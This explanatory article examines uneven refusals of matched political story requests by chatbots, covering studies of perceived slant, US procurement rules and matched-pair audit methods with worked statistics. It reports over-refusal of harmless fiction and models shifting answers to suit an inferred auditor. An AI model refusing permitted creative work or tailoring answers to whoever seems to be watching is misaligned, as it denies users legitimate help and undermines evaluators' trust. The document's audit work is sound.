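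Chance can also make a model look biased. A chatbot picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial help or full compliance). Responses varied more for misinformation requests than for self-harm requests, where Larsen thinks training gives models clearer guidance.

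Suppose a model has no political preference and refuses each election story 30 per cent of the time. Someone who requests each story once has a 21 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.7) of seeing it refuse the Trump story and write the Clinton one. The opposite result is equally likely. If a thousand people try it, about 210 will have apparent proof of bias against Trump and another 210 of bias against Clinton. Which of these results go viral depends on what people already suspect.

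### Whether the difference could be justified

So far the difference has been an accident. A lab could also choose it deliberately, by training its model to write the 2016 story and refuse the 2020 one because the lab considers the second more dangerous.

There is a serious argument for treating the requests differently. In January 2023 millions of Americans wrongly believed Trump had won in 2020, while hardly anyone thought Clinton had been president. Two years earlier, a crowd acting on the belief about Trump had broken into the Capitol. A lab that takes more care with the more dangerous falsehood is applying one standard to both parties, even though the results differ.

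Critics can reply that the refused story doesn't contain the dangerous belief. This is a better reply than Searle's argument that a story is not a claim, because readers do take some beliefs from fiction. People who deny the 2020 result think that Trump won the vote and that officials stole it from him. A story in which he wins, officials certify the result, and he takes the oath in January 2021 contains no theft, so it contradicts the conspiracy theory as well as the historical record. The violence is a reason to take care with stories about secret fraud, but a weak reason to refuse a story about an ordinary victory.

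The story about Stacey Abrams is also hard to reconcile with a policy of special care, because it accuses the official winner of not having won fairly. Her supporters did not attack a legislature, and the effect of Georgia's rules is still in dispute, whereas the fraud claims about 2020 are false. Those differences are good reasons for the two stories to carry different notes, but they don't explain why one got a refusal and the other got no caution at all.

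A more general objection is that any rule based on current misinformation will affect one political party more than the other. This alone doesn't make the rule unfair, and the imbalance can shift as the parties' claims change. Deciding which claims the rule should cover is harder. After the 2016 election, many Democrats told pollsters that Russia had altered the vote totals. A rule covering any widely believed election falsehood would include that claim. If the rule also required the belief to have led to violence, it would cover only the claims about 2020. Both versions are defensible, and staff at a lab might prefer the second without noticing that it exempts their own party's claims. A lab can reduce this risk by choosing its criteria before checking which stories they would cover.

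### How people perceive slant

Users see only the reply, not these causes, and most Americans who have rated models' political answers think the answers lean left. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in the models from seven of the eight companies.

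The ratings didn't match the companies' reputations. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which seemed the least. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, ranked second, although xAI promotes its commitment to unbiased output.

These are perceptions, and a true answer can seem slanted to someone who believes otherwise. That is less of a problem here because most of the questions were about values. One was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people judged the answer left-leaning.

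Comparisons with voters also find that models lean left. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer 46 questions from a 2022 survey of American voters and placed models and voters on the same scale. Strong Republicans averaged about +4.2, strong Democrats averaged about −3, and every model had a negative score. But a model's opinion on gun control doesn't show which stories it will refuse, and a model could lean left and still write both election stories.

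When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less bias in the answers, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. But the neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance", which don't suit a thriller. People also rated only answers, so the study doesn't show how refusals affect trust. Refusing one of two matched requests may well damage trust more than a slanted answer does, because people can see that one user got a story and the other didn't without having to interpret any wording.

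Neutrality can become a way of avoiding the question. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tries to prevent this in training. A second model scores each answer's slant by comparing it with a left-wing and a right-wing version. It also scores helpfulness, so the model being trained can't do well by giving noncommittal answers. Training for even-handed fiction would need a similar safeguard, since a model that refuses every political story would show no slant.

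Outside the United States, uneven treatment doesn't always follow the left-right divide. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon study how well models translate speeches from the European Parliament. Models translated speeches from traditional parties of the left and right better than those from the radical left and far right, but they also did badly on speeches from the Greens. A member of a small party could reasonably feel that the models treated it unfairly, whatever its politics. A lab that compared only one left-wing and one right-wing party might miss this.

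### How the US government responded

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives uneven refusal as one of its reasons. According to the order, one model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied when the request named other races. The order applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and it acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private marketplace.

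Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users want factual information or analysis. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Neither principle fits fiction well. A user who wants a story in which Trump or Clinton wins isn't seeking factual information, and the user prompted any partisan judgement in it. A model that refused only one of the two stories might fail to be a "nonpartisan tool". But the ban covers developers' intentional choices, and most of the causes described above are unintentional. Hall, who co-wrote the study of perceived slant, objects in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to define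 or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which required agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Companies must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also request the results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts, and details of what the company's filters block. They can end a contract if the company refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

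Agencies have since applied it in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) introduced a mandatory contract clause that does not apply to the contractors that manage and operate its sites. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted its own clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the drafts, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

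GSA's final clause is milder in some respects. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure the model answers factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run automated tests, including for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. A partisan story that an official requested would presumably count as solicited. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking has yet to happen, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

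The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. In a memo of 20 October, it told its purchasing staff that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them model contract language that they can adapt to the risks of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A lab that sells to several agencies may therefore face different definitions of bias in different contracts.

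In November 2025, after the White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, the company publicly described its efforts to make Claude even-handed and released the automated method it uses to measure political bias. In *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, Roytburg (2025) reports that Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to describe opposing views well enough to pass as someone who holds them. Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, before Trump's order, so political pressure can't be the only reason.

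## Testing a model with matched pairs of story requests

Hochman sent ChatGPT one request for each side and compared the replies. A sound test does the same with dozens of matched pairs, repeats each request many times, and has people check the scoring. Labs can run such a test before they release a model, and outsiders can also run one because most labs sell direct access to their models.

### Finding a fair pair

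The wording of the two requests is easy to match. If one request is for "a 600-word short story in which Trump wins the 2020 election", the other should be for "a 600-word short story in which Clinton wins the 2016 election", not a poem or a story about an unnamed election.

The events are much harder to match. Clinton conceded the day after the 2016 election, but Trump has spent years denying that he lost in 2020. If a model refuses the Trump story more often, the tester can't tell whether the cause is his party, Trump himself or the dispute over the result. Choosing a different Democrat doesn't help, because no other losing candidate in a modern presidential election has disputed the result for so long.

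Using several imperfect pairs partly solves this problem. Richard Nixon narrowly lost to John F. Kennedy in 1960 and narrowly beat Hubert Humphrey in 1968, so a tester could ask for one story in which Nixon wins in 1960 and another in which Humphrey wins in 1968. Few people still argue about either result. If a model writes both of these but refuses the Trump story, the refusal is probably due to the 2020 election rather than a bias against Republicans.

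A tester can also keep the event the same and change who benefits. In one story a county official secretly alters the 2020 count to help Biden, and in the other he alters it to help Trump. Both contradict the record in the same way, but many people believe something like the first, and a lab could reasonably want the model to add a note to that story alone. The tester should therefore decide before the test which differences will count as faults, because afterward they may be tempted to excuse whatever the model did.

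Requests about invented politicians, such as a Republican governor and a Democratic governor who each take a bribe, match almost perfectly. They show whether the party label alone changes the reply, but not how the model treats real people. Some pairs that seem matched aren't fair. For example, a model may be justified in adding different notes to the story about fraud in 2020 and the one about voter suppression in Georgia, because the evidence settles only the question of fraud.

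### Repeating the requests

The tester should send each request in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, since models can adjust their answers to a user's politics. Alternating between the two sides also helps, because if the lab updates the model halfway through, the change affects both equally.

Each request must be sent several times, because a model that refuses some requests at random will sometimes refuse only one side. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models on political criticism in March 2026 and sent each request five times. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a protest flyer against Trump every time but never wrote one against the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Five tries are enough to reveal a difference that large, but not to distinguish a 10 per cent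 refusal rate from a 20 per cent one.

The wording of a request can affect a model's output more than chance does. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral passage fell between the two sides. Differences between passages with the same model, topic and language made up 88 per cent of the variation. The figure did not change when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, so these differences came from the wording of the requests. A tester who can run 50 requests per side should therefore spread them over perhaps ten wordings, and use the same ten for both sides.

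The tester must also choose which layers of the product to test. The Oversight Board reached the models through cloud services and switched off those services' extra safety filters to measure the models themselves. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users get should test the public app. If a gap appears in the app but not through direct access, the model is probably not the cause.

### Scoring the replies

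A refusal count should include partial refusals. When the Oversight Board asked for limericks satirising political leaders, it counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal. A tester might likewise count a story as a refusal if Trump wins the election in it and then wakes up. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reports that when researchers asked for social media posts opposing a viewpoint, some models wrote posts supporting it 22 per cent of the time. A program that searched the replies for "I can't help with that" would have counted those posts as successes.

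The tester can easily record each story's word count, whether it has a note, and whether that note corrects a particular invention or only reminds the reader that the story is fiction.

Quality and tone require judgement. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of a test the company released in 2025, has the grader compare creative work on originality, structure, writing quality and whether it holds the reader's attention. For tone, a grader can check whether the new president's supporters are happy citizens in one story and a menacing crowd in the other. Replacing the candidates' names with "the winner" and "the loser" before grading reduces the influence of the grader's own politics, although the plot will often reveal who the candidates are.

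Few testers can read thousands of stories, so they usually have another model grade them and ask people to check a sample. The Oversight Board did this well. Two reviewers each labelled 390 replies that had not been used to set up the grader, without seeing the grader's labels or each other's. The reviewers almost always agreed, and the grader matched their final labels 97 per cent of the time.

A tester should expect less agreement about which of two stories is better written than about whether a model refused, since refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Reporting the grader's errors separately for each side is useful because a grader that overlooks faults only in the stories where Democrats win does more harm than one that makes the same mistakes about both sides.

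### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a matched-pair test that other researchers have since reused. The test has 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 US political topics and nine types of task. The topics come from broad areas such as abortion and police reform. Some tasks are essays or analysis, and others begin "write a story" or "tell me a funny story".

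Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies in pairs. It could rate either reply as better or the two as similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

In 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested newer models on the same pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model treated evenly.

| Model | Tested by | Even-handed pairs |
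|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | Anthropic | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Anthropic | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | 82% |
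| Grok 4.3 | *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* | 53% |

Grok's score appears to have fallen sharply between versions, but the two groups of researchers may have set up the models and the grading differently, which could explain some of the drop. In its own comparison, Anthropic tested the Claude models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Gemini still came first, but the difference may account for part of GPT-5's lower score.

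Anthropic also counted refusals and replies that acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests, Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 per cent, and Grok 4 refused almost none. Among the models whose figures Anthropic gave, the share of replies that acknowledged opposing views ranged from 31 per cent for Llama 4 to 46 per cent for Opus 4.1. Frequent concessions to the other side may be good in an essay but are likely to make a story dull.

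These scores show little about fiction in particular. If each type of task had 150 pairs, as the totals imply, a model that treated every "write a story" pair unevenly and everything else perfectly would score 89 per cent, the same as GPT-5. The scores also don't show which side a model favours. A model that scored 95 per cent treated about 68 pairs unevenly, and these could all favour one side or be split between the two.

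The test could also miss a model that adds cautionary notes to one side's stories more often than the other's. Anthropic averaged its refusal and opposing-view measures over the two replies in each pair, so a model that added caveats to every conservative story and no liberal ones would get the same figure as a model that added them to half of each. The even-handedness grade might reflect the difference, but its criteria for creative work don't mention notes. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the story requests and report each side separately.

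### Where the graders disagreed

Anthropic had other models regrade a sample of the replies. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 in 94 per cent of judgements about whether a pair was even-handed, and with GPT-5 in 92 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders who nearly always answer "similar" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between the two Claude models but only 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that either would agree with people.

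*Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by Anthropic, reports in its appendix that the largest gap between Claude and GPT-5 as graders was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded neutral and helpful but only called the issue complex instead of doing the task. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one argument was clearly stronger. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Claude's stricter standard is better for stories, because a user who gets a lifeless outline has had less help than one who gets a lively scene.

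### Audits that use other methods

A month before Anthropic published its test, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checks for answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify it, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one side, or refuse without a valid reason.

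The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and bias was about 30 per cent lower in GPT-5. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to real users show any political bias. But the estimate covers all replies, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often bias appears in election stories. The marking scheme would also need changes for fiction, because a user who wants a rousing victory speech for a character is asking the model to amplify a political view.

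The Future of Free Speech has measured refusals since ChatGPT's early days. Its *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, from February 2024, found that chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of its controversial prompts. The chatbots would often argue one side of a question but not the other, though the evidence for this was anecdotal. In October 2025 the organisation put 64 prompts to each of eight newer models and found fewer refusals, and it now describes outright refusal as rare. All the models except DeepSeek's were more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts. A tester should therefore compare short stories only with other short stories, since changing the form can alter the result as much as changing the party.

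SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tracks how often models help with controversial speech. Its initial ranking of 19 labs put xAI first, Mistral second, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th. Anthropic did badly here and well in its own test partly because SpeechMap measures how willing models are to help, not whether they treat matched requests equally. The prompts also differ, which may explain why Claude refused few requests in Anthropic's test and many in SpeechMap's.

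The Oversight Board compared countries instead of parties. It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of those places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Models refused 34 per cent of requests about those five and 14 per cent about the others. The researchers sent all the requests from Australia, where none of these laws applied.

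A lab could defend part of that gap, since a flyer may endanger a protester in Riyadh but not in London. But that danger is a poor reason to refuse a limerick for a reader in Australia, and it doesn't explain why Taiwan, which protects political speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

### Results from 2026

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from the Center for AI Safety, also built 50 matched topics of its own, such as Obama and Reagan. It scored models separately on how helpful they were and on how similar their tone was across each pair. GPT-5.5 scored 76 per cent for helpfulness but 38 per cent for tone. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the commercial models, with 88 per cent for helpfulness and 47 per cent for tone.

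In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering instead to criticize particular laws and movements. The study treats the two religions as counterparts, one coded right and the other left. Someone could object that Muslims are a small minority in the United States and face different risks. People can therefore disagree about what counts as a fair pair on topics other than elections.

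Amayuelas and colleagues had a model grade 12,318 matched pairs in November 2026 and found 14.5 per cent uneven. The uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, and all 11 models tilted the same way on these topics. Four of the models almost never refused anything but were still less even-handed on these topics, which a tester counting only refusals would have missed.

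Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) tests political even-handedness and election integrity separately. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Earlier that year, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8 in longer conversations about elections. A model could presumably score better on election integrity by becoming more cautious about false election material, so a lab should check that the model hasn't also started refusing more election stories.

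### Objections to these audits

Most of the audits use models to grade the replies. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three models from different developers grade the same pairs, the share graded even-handed ranged from 85.9 to 97.2 per cent. That spread is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Anthropic's results. But the three models' grades matched on which topics were worst and which way the replies leaned, so an audit's patterns deserve more trust than its overall percentage. A lab can also ask people to judge the replies. In the study of perceived slant that Harrison describes, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias, and their agreement is harder to dismiss than one model's grade.

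Test prompts also carry less context than real ones. Anthropic's test sends a single short request, whereas a novelist may spend weeks revising chapters with a model that has learned much about her politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models changed their answers depending on who seemed to be asking. The answers shifted noticeably to the right for a conservative Republican but hardly to the left for a progressive. The paper argues that models already answer a standard audit as if a left-leaning person had sent it. The study used political questions rather than story requests, but a tester can guard against the problem by adding the same description of the user to both requests, then repeating the test with a different description.

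A published test can lose value once developers train on similar material. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs across Anthropic's 60 broad categories and nine task types to train a model to be more even-handed. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but a good score on those categories may then be weaker evidence of how the model handles requests outside them, such as one for an alternate history of 2020, so testers should keep some pairs unpublished.

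Anthropic's and OpenAI's main tests focus on the United States and on English. This is a serious limitation, because in Amayuelas's study the language of the request explained about five times as much of the consistent variation as the choice of model did. Some of that difference could come from the translations, since every model received the same ones. But a lab that has tested election stories only in English has little reason to assume that its model treats rival parties in Brazil or Turkey alike.

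A model can also treat matched requests equally by refusing both, so an audit should report the refusal rates as well as the gap between them. When the Oversight Board asked models for arguments and limericks in favour of violence against leaders, they refused 94 per cent of the requests for the permissive countries and 92 per cent for the restrictive ones. Refusing nearly everything may be right for calls to violence, but a model that did the same with election stories would be useless to novelists, whatever their politics.

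A final objection is that an accurate model can seem partisan when the facts on a contested issue favour one side, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* points out. This is a problem for the notes a model adds to the stories, though not for paired stories that differ only in who wins. If a model truthfully corrects the fraud story but reports a disagreement after the Abrams story, it will look uneven to a grader that only compares the two notes.

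### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester asks a model 50 times for a story in which Trump wins in 2020 and 50 times for one in which Clinton wins in 2016. The model refuses the Trump story 9 times (18 per cent) and the Clinton story twice (4 per cent), a gap of 14 percentage points. All figures in this example are invented.

Some of the gap could be due to chance. The usual estimate of its standard error is √(0.18 × 0.82/50 + 0.04 × 0.96/50), or about 6.1 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the 14-point gap gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 26 points. The model probably does refuse the Trump story more often, but the difference could be slight or very large. The formula is also rough with so few refusals, and Fisher's exact test gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05.

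If the tester made 200 tries for each story and the refusal rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to roughly 8 to 20 points. That would be strong evidence of a fault in this pair.

A difference in how the model treats one pair of requests would not be evidence that it leans towards Democrats in general. Repeating the requests only measures that difference more precisely, and the two requests differ in more than party. The lab may have trained the model to refuse misinformation about the 2020 election, for instance, and the same model might refuse Democratic stories more often on other subjects. Testing for a general lean requires more pairs, covering other subjects.

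The tester builds 40 pairs about different events and notes which side's story the model refuses more often in each. The model refuses the Republican story more often in 27 pairs and the Democratic story more often in 13. If the model had no lean, either result would be equally likely in each pair, and the tester would expect about 20 each way. By the sign test, a model with no lean would produce a split at least as lopsided as 27 to 13, in either direction, with a probability of about 0.04.

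This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a general lean. If one pair had gone the other way, the split would have been 26 to 14 and the probability about 0.08. The sign test also ignores the size of each gap, so a difference of one refusal counts as much as a difference of thirty. And it assumes that the pairs are independent. If 15 of the 40 were about the 2020 election, one quirk in how the model handles that election could push all 15 in the same direction.

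If the tester checked each of the 40 pairs separately at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two would look uneven even if the model were perfectly fair. The tester might then be tempted to publish only those two, which would look like proof of bias.

### What each failure looks like and how to fix it

| Failure | How it shows in the results | What would probably fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses one subject | A large gap in every pair about one event, and little elsewhere | Training examples with complete stories about that event |
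| The model leans one way | Most pairs tilt the same way across many events | Clearer guidance for raters, and training on matched pairs |
| A filter blocks one side | A gap in the public app that disappears with direct access | A filter that judges the whole text instead of keywords |
| Notes appear on one side only | Similar refusal rates, but different numbers of notes | A rule about which inventions need a note, whoever they favour |
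| One side gets worse stories | Similar refusal rates, but shorter or duller stories | Training that rewards equal quality |
| The model refuses both sides | A small gap, with high refusal rates on both sides | Training that rewards writing the story as well as balance |
| The grader is unfair | People overrule the grader more often on one side | New grading instructions and another human check |

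Changing the system prompt is the quickest repair. In SpeechMap's tests, xAI's Grok 4 Fast complied with only about 78 per cent of requests. After xAI rewrote the system prompt, the model's two versions complied with 94 and 98 per cent. But a new prompt can fix one fault and introduce another. When *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, their tone became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

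Training can improve both at once. In the same study, training Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on roughly 500 prompts for each aim raised its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 per cent and its score for consistency of tone from 21 to 62 per cent. Its score on Anthropic's pairs rose from 82 to 98 per cent, although the training prompts looked quite different. The improvement might therefore extend to election stories, but a lab would have to test that.

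After any repair, the lab should rerun all the pairs, along with some requests that the model ought to decline, such as one for a realistic report of next week's election result. The added requests are needed because a model that has stopped refusing anything would also show no gap between paired requests.
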